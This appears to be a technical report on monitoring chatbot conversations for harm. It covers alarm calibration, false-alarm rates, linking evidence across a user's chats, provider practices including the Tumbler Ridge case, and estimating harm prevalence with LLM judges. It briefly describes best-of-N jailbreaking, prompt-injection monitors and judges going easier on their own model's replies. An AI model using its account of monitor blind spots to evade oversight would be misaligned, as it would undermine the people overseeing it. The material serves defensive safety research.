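Every monitor kept false alarms within the target. The e-valuator with a calibrated alarm level had the highest recall, while the single thresholds raised alarms earlier. Recall stayed below 80% for all of them, which Schirmer and colleagues attribute to the signal. On FineHarm, a collection of single exchanges, they used a classifier trained to detect harm as the text appears, and recall was close to 100%.

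The test on maths solutions is better evidence of the signal's effect than the comparison between FineHarm and the red-teaming data, which differ in other ways too. The maths test changed only the signal and kept the problems and the model fixed. At a target false alarm rate of 30%, monitors that used a dedicated checking model caught more than 90% of wrong solutions. Monitors that used the solving model's own confidence in its words, which requires no extra model, caught about 50%. A provider whose monitor misses too much would probably gain more from a better signal than from a more sophisticated alarm rule.

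Sadhuka and colleagues got results much less favourable to single thresholds. On a set of general-knowledge questions with a target of 40% false alarms, the e-valuator caught 78% of failed runs and a calibrated single threshold caught 36%. However, the threshold also fell much further below the target, with a false-alarm rate of 12% compared with the e-valuator's 31%. One possible reason is that the scores were probabilities that a language model wrote out as text. Such probabilities tend to be round numbers, which leaves few thresholds to choose from.

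The two papers also disagree about speed. On maths problems with a 30% target, Sadhuka and colleagues found that the e-valuator stopped failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, while every other method took at least 6.8. Schirmer and colleagues, also using maths problems, found the single thresholds faster. The papers used different models and signals, so a provider can't tell from either result which rule would be faster on its own traffic.

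### How early the alarm comes

Schirmer and colleagues measure detection delay as the fraction of a harmful conversation that has passed when the alarm is raised, averaged over the harmful conversations that the monitor catches. This can make a better monitor look worse. Suppose one monitor catches 60 harmful conversations, each 40% of the way through, and a second catches the same 60 at the same point, plus 20 more at 90%. The second monitor's average delay is 52.5%, compared with 40% for the first, although it is never later on any conversation. This effect may explain some of the e-valuator's longer delay on the red-teaming data, where it caught more conversations. It doesn't explain the longer delay on FineHarm, where the single thresholds had both higher recall and shorter delays.

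An alarm can have a short delay and still come too late. In a 10-turn conversation, an alarm on turn 4 has a delay of 40%, but if the first harmful reply came on turn 2, the user has already received it. An alarm on turn 8 has a delay of 80%, yet it is in time if the harm would have come on turn 9.

Yan and colleagues instead measure the lead, the number of turns between the alarm and the first harmful reply. A lead of zero is still in time, because their detector runs before the chatbot replies. On three collections of attacks, five classifiers that judge each turn separately had average leads between −0.89 and −0.07 turns, so their alarms typically came too late. They also flagged 11.5% to 23.8% of harmless conversations. SafeDream, the detector based on cumulative sums, raised its alarms 1.06 to 1.20 turns early on average and flagged 6.6% to 8.0% of harmless conversations. Its training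 on other conversations from the same collections probably helped.

### When future conversations differ from the calibration data

All these calibrated guarantees assume that future harmless conversations resemble the calibration set. A new version of the chatbot, a new group of users or a new feature can break this assumption. The way the provider builds the set can also break it. If reviewers leave out the conversations they cannot agree on, the remaining ones are easier than real traffic, and the true false-alarm rate will be higher than the target.

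The false-alarm rate can rise a lot when the data differ from those used to set the threshold. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports a test of safety checks for AI agents in which the calibrated threshold flagged none of 192 harmless replies from each of two models. After the wording of the requests and the format of the source material changed, the same threshold flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model (7.8%) and 69 of 192 from the other (35.9%). Mishra and colleagues set CRA-Net's threshold on their synthetic conversations, and it then flagged 11.6% or 20.0% of about 1,000 ordinary chats, depending on which version of the synthetic data they had used.

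*ConformalGuard* (2026), a paper on filtering phishing emails, bounds how much a change in harmless traffic can weaken a false-alarm guarantee. If ε is the total variation distance between old and new harmless traffic, meaning the largest change in the probability of any event, the guaranteed false-alarm rate rises from α to α + ε. With ε = 1%, a 5% guarantee becomes 6%, which is tolerable, but a 0.1% guarantee becomes 1.1%. The lowest targets are therefore the easiest for a change in traffic to break, and they also need the most data.

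Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to correct for some changes by reweighting. For example, if coding chats have doubled their share of traffic, the provider can give more weight to the coding chats in the calibration set. This doesn't help with kinds of conversation that are missing from the set, which the provider has to collect and label. Monitoring the traffic for changes can show when to do so, but it doesn't restore the guarantee in the meantime.

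Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average false-alarm rate across harmless conversations. Suppose 90% of these conversations are short and have a false-alarm rate of 3%, while the other 10% are long and have a rate of 23%. The overall rate is the guaranteed 5%, but a long conversation is almost eight times as likely as a short one to trigger a false alarm. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that scores may change systematically with the turn number and suggest a separate threshold for each turn as future work.

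### Good ranking without usable alarms

A detector can rank conversations well and still be useless at the false-alarm rate a provider can tolerate. If 92% of harmless conversations score lower than every harmful one and the other 8% score higher than every harmful one, the AUROC is 0.92. But a threshold that flags 5% of harmless conversations would flag no harmful ones.

Gao found a real case much like this. The monitors used an AI agent's internal activity to predict whether the agent would follow malicious instructions hidden in the data it was processing. One had an AUROC of 0.922 over individual attempts. Gao set its threshold in advance for a false-alarm rate of 5% per test case, with each case covering up to ten attempts at the same task. At that threshold, the monitor caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions at least once.

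Other monitors in the same experiment, by contrast, had false alarm rates of 18.7% to 20.0% at thresholds intended for 10%. Gao calculates that a rate of 18.7% or more would occur less than 0.2% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, so the two sets probably differed in some relevant way. The experiment was small, with slightly fewer harmful cases than the 40 Gao had planned, and it tested agents, not chats. But Gao credits *PrefixGuard* (2026), a study of failure warnings for agents on four benchmarks, with showing earlier that a monitor can rank cases well without giving useful first alerts.

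In another of Gao's tests, a monitor had an AUROC of 0.874, but only 23 independent harmless tasks were available for calibration. A 10% false-alarm target with 95% confidence requires 29, so no threshold qualified and the monitor never raised an alarm. Its false-alarm rate and recall were therefore both zero, and a report that left out recall would make the monitor look excellent.

Choosing detectors by AUROC can lead to worse alarms. Gao retrained a monitor that predicts refusals to focus on false-alarm rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% target its recall rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. The result is exploratory, and a version for the 5% target made recall much worse. Providers should compare detectors by their recall at the false-alarm rate they intend to use.

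### How many alarms are correct

Even a monitor that meets its false-alarm target can have low precision when harmful conversations are rare. The general formula is

precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate)

Corll reports a recall of 90.8% and a false-alarm rate of 1.20% for the peak-plus-accumulation formula. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor with these rates would raise 908 correct alarms and 11,988 false ones in a million conversations, a precision of 7.0%.

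The table shows how precision depends on prevalence. The last column optimistically assumes that the provider could reduce false alarms to 0.1% without losing recall.

| Share of conversations that are harmful | Precision at 1.20% false alarms | Precision at 0.1% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.5% (Corll's test set) | 81.5% | 98% |
| 1% | 43% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 7.0% | 48% |
| 0.01% | 0.8% | 8% |

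Perfect recall would raise the monitor's precision only from 7.0% to 7.7% at a prevalence of 0.1%. For half of its alarms to be correct at its current recall, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09%. Guaranteeing that rate on average takes about 1,100 harmless calibration conversations, and guaranteeing it with 95% confidence takes about 3,300.

Whether 7% precision is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. It is too low for blocking users, since 13 out of 14 blocks would be mistakes. It can work well for a first filter, because a second check has to examine only 1.3% of conversations. Suppose a slower judge confirms 90% of the correct alarms and 5% of the false ones. That leaves 817 correct alarms and 599 false ones, so precision rises to 58% and overall recall falls to 82%. The provider should measure the judge's error rates on conversations that the first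 monitor has flagged, since harmless conversations that trigger one detector may well trigger another.

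## Joining risk signals from separate conversations of one user

A monitor that scores each conversation separately leaves out evidence from the user's earlier conversations. Suppose one user in 1,000 is planning serious harm, and a warning sign is four times as common in such users' conversations as in other people's. One conversation with the sign raises the probability that the user is planning harm from 0.1% to 0.4%. Five such conversations, if they are independent, multiply the odds by 4⁵ = 1,024 and raise the probability to 51%, but a monitor that scores each one separately never goes above 0.4%.

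Some patterns can't be seen in any single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one works. If each variation has an independent 0.5% chance of working, there is a 78% chance that at least one of 300 will work.

Joining conversations also accumulates false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per conversation, a harmless user with 100 independent conversations has a 63% chance of at least one flag. Requiring five flags would cut that to 0.3%, but it would never catch someone who planned an attack in four chats. The provider needs a threshold calibrated on users rather than conversations. The calibration methods used for single conversations still work if each harmless user contributes one number, such as their highest score in a month.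 A false-alarm rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence would again take 2,995 harmless cases, but someone would now have to read a month of one user's chats for each case.

### What to carry over, and for how long

Scores take up little space and reveal little about the user, but two low scores can't show that two chats fit together. Flags are cruder and work best for repeated violations of a clear rule. For example, Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that ChatGPT users who seek sexual material involving children first lose access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure and a report to the police.

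A written summary of each conversation takes much less compute to process than the full text, but it loses some of the meaning and can contain mistakes. Judges also miss more in long transcripts. Twenty conversations of 50 turns, at 400 tokens per turn, come to 400,000 tokens, while twenty summaries of 100 tokens come to 2,000.

The retention period limits how slow a pattern the monitor can catch. If someone has a suspicious conversation every two weeks, a 30-day window contains at most three of them. In the example above, three conversations raise the probability to 6%, and it stays there however long the pattern continues. The provider could instead keep all the evidence and let it fade:

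evidence = sum of ln(LRᵢ) × 0.5^(ageᵢ / half-life)

With a half-life of 30 days, the same pattern would level off at about 13% after each new conversation. Fading makes sense because people recover from crises, but it requires longer storage.

Providers must also decide when to use earlier chats and who can read them. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained staff who assess flagged accounts, including patterns of behaviour over time. Some business customers have zero data retention, meaning the provider does not keep their prompts or the replies. For them, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems search related requests for patterns without showing the content to OpenAI's staff. Since June 2026, Anthropic has instead required such customers to accept 30 days of retention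 to use its most capable models. The table also includes OpenAI's safety summaries for ChatGPT.

| Arrangement | What carries over | How long | What triggers its use | Who or what receives it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety summaries | Short written notes | A limited time, not specified | A serious safety concern | ChatGPT, when it writes a reply |
| OpenAI's account review | Flagged chats and patterns over time | Not specified | An automated flag | Trained staff, and in some cases the police |
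| Private Safety Processing | Full content, in storage or under keys that the customer controls | Not specified | Automated detection of a pattern | The customer gets the full alert, OpenAI only its category and severity |
| Anthropic's retention rule | Prompts and replies | 30 days, or longer if flagged or if the law requires it | For human review, an automated flag, for example | A small group of approved reviewers |

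### OpenAI's safety summaries

In May 2026, OpenAI described safety summaries, which are short, factual notes about earlier conversations that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and may then refuse to give harmful details, try to calm the situation or direct the user to help. Mental health experts advised OpenAI on when to create a summary, how much earlier context might be relevant and how long the model should keep considering it.

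The work covers only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, though OpenAI may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. The summaries are separate from ChatGPT's ordinary memory, which personalises replies. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can still use limited context for safety when memory is off, and can also do so in temporary chats. The page explains how users can review and correct ordinary memories but describes no such control for safety context.

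OpenAI tested the updates on sets of conversations in which the risk became clear only over time. On GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, safe-response performance improved by 52% for harm to others and by 39% for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI again doesn't report the underlying rates, but if these are relative gains, the earlier rates were at most 1/1.52 = 66% and 1/1.39 = 72%, so at least a third of responses in the harm-to-others tests were not safe before the change. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use the context more carefully, so the summaries may not account for all of the improvement.

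In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. The factuality score is more concerning. If the scale starts at 1, that average could mean that two thirds of the summaries lost one point each, or that one in six got the lowest score and the rest got a 5. A mistake in a summary can also do more damage than a mistake in a turn score, because it may affect several later conversations.

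OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries. That suggests the summaries do little harm to ordinary use, but it is harder to handle users such as crime writers and nurses, whose harmless chats resemble dangerous ones. OpenAI doesn't report how often ChatGPT writes a summary about such a user, or how many dangerous patterns it misses in real traffic. All the reported gains come from internal tests that imitate high-risk situations, so it is unknown whether the summaries have made any real user safer. OpenAI would have to compare what happens to users with and without summaries, and much of that happens outside the chat.

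### An outside test of alerts to parents

OpenAI also sends safety alerts to parents who have linked their account to their teenager's. *ChatGPT for Teens*, an October 2026 assessment by the US non-profit Common Sense Media, tested what triggers these alerts. The testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent account. They played four teenagers, one suicidal, one self-harming and two with eating disorders, in sessions that lasted from under five minutes to an hour. Every conversation contained explicit disclosures, but no parent account received an alert.

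Accounts that the testers used for longer did produce alerts. Before OpenAI launched its teen version in August, the testers sent 990 prompts from one account over several weeks, including 541 that psychiatrists had judged to warrant crisis resources. The account produced two alerts, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure. After the launch, the testers sent 450 prompts from another account, 251 of them at crisis level. This produced two more alerts, each within an hour of testing on the topic. Common Sense Media concludes that alerts seem to depend on accumulated history rather than on how severe a disclosure is.

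OpenAI disputes the test. It told Common Sense Media that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and later added this to its help page. In a statement to Engadget for *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, it said that most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were active. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for longer than three hours, but did not say how many. Even a few would be informative, because if six independent accounts had working links and none produced an alert, we could be 95% confident that the chance of an alert in such a session was below 39%.

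The evidence that alerts require a long history is weaker. One of the alerts after the launch concerned a test on 28 August, three days after that round of testing began, so the account may not have had weeks of history unless the testers had used it earlier. History was also not the only difference between the accounts, since the new ones were free and those in the published alerts were paid. A better test would use accounts linked several days in advance, only half of them with a history of sensitive chats, and give both groups the same disclosure.

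If OpenAI's rule requires accumulated evidence before an alert, it has a serious flaw, because a user's first disclosure can be an emergency. A provider can avoid this by running two alarms, one for a single severe conversation and one for a pattern across conversations. To keep the total false-alarm rate per user to at most 1%, it could calibrate each alarm to 0.5%.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, a shooter killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to AP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026), OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police. She had also used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released her name.

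The case involves four separate questions: whether OpenAI detected the risk, set the right threshold for action, had enough capacity to review the case, and linked the accounts. Detection worked for the first account. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system detected it and that staff then reviewed it. He does not say whether the system ever flagged the second account. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) relays a report in *Mother Jones*, which does not disclose its sources, that conversations about violence continued on the second account. If so, OpenAI either failed to detect them or failed to act on what it detected.

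The threshold for action clearly mattered for the first account, because the reviewers found enough to ban the user but not the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required before contacting the police. OpenAI has since made the criteria more flexible, because a user may never mention a target, a method and a time. O'Leary writes that OpenAI would report the same account today. It is unclear whether a report would have prevented the attack, since the police already knew the shooter from earlier mental health contacts.

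A lower threshold would also flag many more harmless people. Suppose 100 of a billion users are planning an attack, and a monitor catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 0.001% of the harmless users. That is about 10,000 people, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. OpenAI gave a related reason for its caution in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), saying that an unannounced police visit can be distressing and raises privacy concerns.

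O'Leary writes that OpenAI had a system to catch banned users who open new accounts, but it missed this user. If a monitor can't link a new account to the old one, it has to treat the owner as unknown. Even if the evidence on the old account had raised the odds of violence a thousandfold, none of it would count toward the new account. OpenAI has promised better detection of repeat violators, but looser matching would sometimes link two people who share a device or a home, and one person's record would be applied to the other. About eight months passed between the ban and the attack, so a monitor that kept evidence for only 30 days would have lost the old record even with a perfect match.

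### Review backlogs

A shortage of reviewers does not seem to have been the problem with the first account, since Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. But review capacity limits how far a provider can lower its thresholds. If the 10,000 flags in the example arrived every week and each took half an hour to review, OpenAI would need 125 full-time reviewers. If a lower threshold tripled the flags and the staff stayed the same, the backlog would grow by 20,000 cases a week. After four weeks, a new case at the back of the queue would wait eight weeks.

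Parental alerts leave much less time for review. OpenAI's head of youth and families told Engadget that full-time employees review all flagged content before parents are alerted, and that the company aims to notify parents within an hour. In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, one critic, Golin, asks how many chats OpenAI flags each day, how many people review them and how long each review takes. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether a late alert results from a missed signal or a review backlog.

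Better scores can shorten the review queue. In early internal tests, OpenAI's new classifier for images of child sexual abuse reduced the number of images that needed review by 48% while finding roughly as many abusive ones. Its flags were also about twice as likely to be correct, which is consistent with finding roughly the same number of abusive images in 52% as many reviews (1/0.52 ≈ 1.9). Reviewing cases in order of severity lets reviewers reach the most urgent ones sooner, but cases with middling scores may wait a long time.

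Changing a threshold creates a backlog, because old cases keep their old verdicts until someone reviews them again. Canada's AI minister said OpenAI would recheck previously flagged cases under its new criteria, but the company did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

### The privacy trade-off

A joined record reveals more about a person than any single chat, and people may use separate chats to keep parts of their lives apart. Stored conversations can also become public. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that the British Columbia government, survivors and witnesses are suing OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and that on 3 December 2026 a judge ordered the release of the shooter's chat logs with only narrow redactions.

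Alerts can put a user in danger too. One of Common Sense Media's invented teenagers has an abusive father and tells ChatGPT that he would kill her if it contacted him. More reliable alerts to parents could increase the danger to such a user. OpenAI gives parents only limited information and no access to the chats, which protects some of the teenager's privacy but doesn't remove this danger. A provider could offer to contact another trusted adult instead.

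Short retention reduces how much a leak or a court order can expose, but it also hides slow patterns. Thirty days of records can show a burst of jailbreak attempts but not a grievance that builds over a year. Restricting the notes to a narrow purpose, as with safety summaries, prevents the provider from using them for personalisation. However, users mostly have to trust the provider to follow that restriction, and the provider can loosen it later.

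Restricting access to the data also protects users. Anthropic records every human access to the retained data in a log that reviewers cannot change. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing restricts access further by showing staff only the category and severity of an alert. Staff therefore can't check the context themselves, even though most alarms for rare harms are false. Customers can investigate alerts in their own systems and share evidence if they want to appeal. This should work well when an employee misuses a company's account, but a customer who is responsible for the misuse has little reason to share anything. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted at the time of the preview that OpenAI had given few details on how it would handle false positives.

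Researchers can avoid much of the privacy problem by not linking conversations, as Anthropic did when it restricted a study of user disempowerment to single transcripts, but then they cannot measure harm that builds across chats. Automated analysis of encrypted data might allow both linking and privacy, but so far OpenAI has offered Private Safety Processing only for business and developer accounts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. It does not cover consumer ChatGPT, which both the Tumbler Ridge shooter and Common Sense Media's testers used.

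## Estimating how often harm occurs across a deployment

Alarms flag individual conversations and users, but a provider needs an estimate for the whole deployment to judge whether a new model is safer than the last one or how many people a harm affects. Producing that estimate takes five steps: choosing the unit to count, drawing a sample, labelling it, correcting for labelling errors and stating the uncertainty.

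### Choosing the unit

Suppose one week's log covers 1,000 users, each with 10 conversations of 20 messages. Reviewers correctly flag 30 messages, which come from 15 conversations involving 5 users.

| Unit | Flagged | Total | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Message | 30 | 200,000 | 0.015% |
| Conversation | 15 | 10,000 | 0.15% |
| User | 5 | 1,000 | 0.5% |

All three rates are correct, but the highest is 33 times the lowest, and different changes affect them. If users send twice as many harmless messages, the message rate halves even though the harm affects just as many people. A rate per reply makes sense for harms that can occur in a single reply, such as dangerous instructions, while a rate per user is more informative for harms that build up in a person.

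Platforms that show the same content to many people often measure harm by counting views. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks a policy. An image that nobody sees adds nothing to this rate. In a private chat, each reply usually has one reader, so counting replies gives much the same result as counting views.

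### Drawing and labelling a sample

A provider can't estimate how often harm occurs by counting alarms, because most alarms for rare harms are false and the count leaves out missed cases. The count also changes whenever someone moves the alarm threshold, even if users and the model behave as before. User reports are no substitute, since at Pinterest they correlate only weakly with measured prevalence.

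The simplest sound method is to label a random sample, but for rare harms this wastes most of the reviewers' time. A provider can do better by sampling suspicious conversations more heavily and correcting for that afterwards. Suppose a million conversations include 1,000 harmful ones. A monitor with the recall (90.8%) and false-alarm rate (1.20%) of Corll's peak-plus-accumulation formula flags 12,896 conversations, of which 908 are harmful. Reviewers then read 1,000 of the flagged conversations and 9,000 of the others. They might find 70 harmful ones in the flagged group and one in the rest. Each flagged conversation in the sample stands for 12.9 conversations, and each unflagged one for 110, so the estimate is

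70 × 12.9 + 1 × 110 = 1,013

The margin of error is roughly ±280 conversations, compared with ±620 for a random sample of the same size. A random sample would need about 48,000 conversations to get the same margin. The monitor's mistakes don't bias the estimate, because its flags only determine which conversations the reviewers read.

Pinterest's system does this with a continuous risk score. The chance of selecting an item is proportional to its views times its score plus a small constant, and the estimate weights each item by one over that chance. Without the constant, an item with a score of zero could never be selected or count towards the estimate. However, a single heavily weighted item can change the estimate a lot. In the example, a second harmful conversation among the unflagged ones would raise it by 110.

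A language model then labels Pinterest's sample against the written policy. This is about 15 times faster than human review and costs less than a tenth as much, so Pinterest can afford a daily estimate. Before launching a new measurement, Pinterest compares the model's labels with the majority vote of three human labellers. However, machine labelling again introduces errors, this time into the estimate itself.

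### Correcting for labelling errors

If a provider knows how often its labeller makes mistakes, it can work backwards from the flagged share to the true rate. The flagged share has two parts:

flagged share = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for judges:

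true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

With a recall of 90.8%, a false-alarm rate of 1.20% and 1.29% of conversations flagged, the estimated true rate is (1.29 − 1.20) / (90.8 − 1.20) = 0.10%. If the false-alarm rate is really 1.1%, the estimate is about twice as high, at 0.21%. If it is 1.3%, the estimate falls below zero. Recall matters much less, since lowering it to 80% would raise the original estimate only to 0.11%.

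The provider would therefore have to know the false-alarm rate extremely well. Corll measured it on 10,066 harmless conversations, a large test for this field, but sampling error alone leaves a range of about 1.0% to 1.4%. The corrected true rate could then be anything from zero to 0.33%. Narrowing that to 0.1% give or take 0.02 percentage points would require labeling over a million harmless conversations. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, likewise warns that the corrected count becomes meaningless when about one case in a thousand is real, so it applies the correction only to reports that pass a first filter, 78% of which are real cases. This gives a stable figure for those reports but leaves out any real cases the filter missed.

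The correction is much more stable for common problems. In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a classifier found security flaws in 26.1% of skills, which are add-ons for AI agents. It had a false-alarm rate of almost 6% and a recall of 82.5%, so the false alarms nearly offset the missed flaws, and the corrected rate was 26.5%.

A labeller with low recall can make harm look much rarer than it is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge for multi-turn agents that caught only about a fifth of known failure patterns. If such a judge flags 10% of cases, the true rate could be 29% to 56%. The paper presents this range as only illustrative, because the recall figure counts types of failure while the correction needs recall per turn. An error rate must use the same unit as the rate it corrects. The judge flagged nothing in one set of conversations, but without human labels a result of zero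 puts no upper limit on the true rate.

Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate and applies the correction only when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. This keeps the daily figure steady, but for very rare harms the false-alarm rate would nearly always exceed that threshold.

### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, avoid estimating the labeller's error rates separately. A model labels a large set of conversations, people label a small random sample of the same traffic, and the estimate is

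judge's rate on the large set + (human rate − judge's rate) on the small sample

Suppose a judge finds flattery in 22% of a million conversations. In a random sample of 1,000 of them, the judge flags 23% and people flag 20.5%. The estimated rate of flattery is 22% + (20.5% − 23%) = 19.5%. The judge flags a slightly larger share of the sample than of the full million, and the formula adjusts for that.

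The estimate is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the judge is, but a more accurate judge makes it more precise. If the true rate is 20% and the judge has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the margin of error is ±1.5 percentage points, compared with ±2.5 points from the 1,000 human labels alone.

With a poor judge, the method can do worse than human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this with a constant λ that controls how much the judge counts:

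estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. If the large set is big enough, the estimate with the best λ has 1 − ρ² times the variance of the human-only estimate, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones.

This helps very little with rare harms. With a true rate of 0.1% and Corll's recall and false-alarm rate, the original method would make the margin of error about 3.5 times wider than using human labels alone, because 13 out of 14 flags are wrong. The best λ would make it only 3% narrower than that baseline. Here, the monitor is far more useful for choosing which conversations people should read, as in the sampling example.

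*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the older correction lets a provider, in principle, measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for several chatbots, while prediction-powered inference needs new human labels for each. Reuse is safe only if the judge makes the same mistakes on every chatbot's replies. That is doubtful, because Weilnhammer and colleagues found evidence that judges rate replies by their own model as less concerning.

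### How sure the estimate is

Reviewers who find no harmful conversation in a random sample still can't conclude that there are none. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding nothing in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the rule of three:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / n

If reviewers find no harm in 10,000 conversations, we can be 95% confident that the rate of harmful conversations is below 0.03%. A service with 100 million conversations a day could still have up to 30,000 harmful ones daily. This limit assumes that reviewers recognise every case. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to 0.06%.

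Conversations by the same user are not independent, so a sample contains less information than its size suggests. The standard adjustment is

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of conversations per user and ρ is here the correlation between two conversations of the same user. For a rare harm, a correlation of 0.3 means that if one of a user's conversations is harmful, another has about a 30% chance of being harmful too. With 10 conversations from each of 1,000 users, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so 10,000 conversations are worth about 2,700. The limit after finding nothing rises from 0.03% to roughly 0.11%.

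A provider can avoid most of this loss by taking one conversation from each of 10,000 users. It then has to weight each conversation by how many conversations that user had, or the estimate will underrepresent heavy users.

When an estimate has several sources of error, its uncertainty interval is easier to find by simulation than with a formula. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this when estimating how often reviewers of scientific papers raise similar points. Each simulation draws 82 papers at random with replacement, keeping all the reviews of a paper together. It also draws new error rates for the judge, based on how many cases were used to validate it, and calculates the corrected rate. The middle 95% of the results from 10,000 repetitions form the interval. The method would also work for chats, with the provider drawing users instead of papers.

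### When the labeller's errors follow a pattern

Correcting for average error rates can fail badly when the errors differ between the groups being compared. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested this on 1.25 million news comments that crowd workers had already rated. They asked whether comments get more toxic deeper in a thread, where each comment replies to the one above.

According to the crowd's labels, toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points per level of reply depth. When Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the same comments, toxicity rose by 0.93 points per level, mainly because Haiku wrongly flagged more comments that used the word "you". It flagged 12% of harmless comments without the word and 51% of those with at least four second-person words, compared with 6% and 10% for a single crowd worker. Deeper replies address someone more often, so Haiku flagged more of them. Rewriting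 these comments in the third person removed two thirds of the false rise.

Yue and Vance then applied the textbook correction, which divides the trend by recall minus the false-alarm rate. That difference was about 0.46, so the correction increased the false rise from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level. The division would undo the effect of errors that are equally common at every depth, since those only weaken a real trend, but it magnifies any false trend that errors create. They repeated the correction for 471 combinations of labeller, dataset and trend, each with 500 simulated validation samples. In 89% of the combinations, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true value less than 90% of the time, and in the median combination, none of the intervals contained it.

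In a 5% sample of the comments, Haiku flagged 22.3%, with a recall of 65.0% and a false-alarm rate of 18.8%. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives an overall rate of (22.3 − 18.8) / (65.0 − 18.8) = 7.6%, and the crowd's rate was 7.5%. The two rates are expected to agree because the error rates come from the same comments. Their agreement does mean, however, that the study is not evidence against correcting an overall rate, only against using one pair of error rates to compare groups.

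Haiku did not over-flag "you" in conversations between people and chatbots, so this bias may not affect chat monitoring, but others could. Suppose 0.1% of both short and long conversations are harmful, and a judge with 90.8% recall has a false-alarm rate of 1% on short conversations and 2% on long ones. If short conversations make up 80% of the harmless traffic, the average false-alarm rate is 1.2%. Correcting both groups with that average gives an estimated harm rate below zero for short conversations and about 1% for long ones, which is about ten times the true rate.

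The remedy is to collect human labels in each group, or to collect them for the cases that most affect the comparison. Yue and Vance's method, Threadsafe, takes the second approach, and about 1,000 well-chosen human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend.

### OpenAI's simulated deployments

Providers would like to know these rates before they release a model. In July 2026, OpenAI published a forecasting method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers take real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next reply. A judge checks these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share it flags is the forecast. After the release, the same judge checks real replies from the new model.

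A test of this method on releases in the GPT-5 series used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale over 60 pairs of harm category and release, and the forecasts were generally within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real rates.

The simulation's forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the real rates published for GPT-5.4. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some categories are over 100 times as common as others, so any forecast that gets their rough order right will correlate strongly. Using the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2, as the forecast gives a correlation of about 0.87.

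Williams and colleagues made a similar comparison. They had predicted that the simulation would be more accurate than assuming the previous model's rate, but overall it was not (p = 0.66). It was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, hardly better than chance. Many rates had barely changed between the two models, so the previous rate was already a close estimate.

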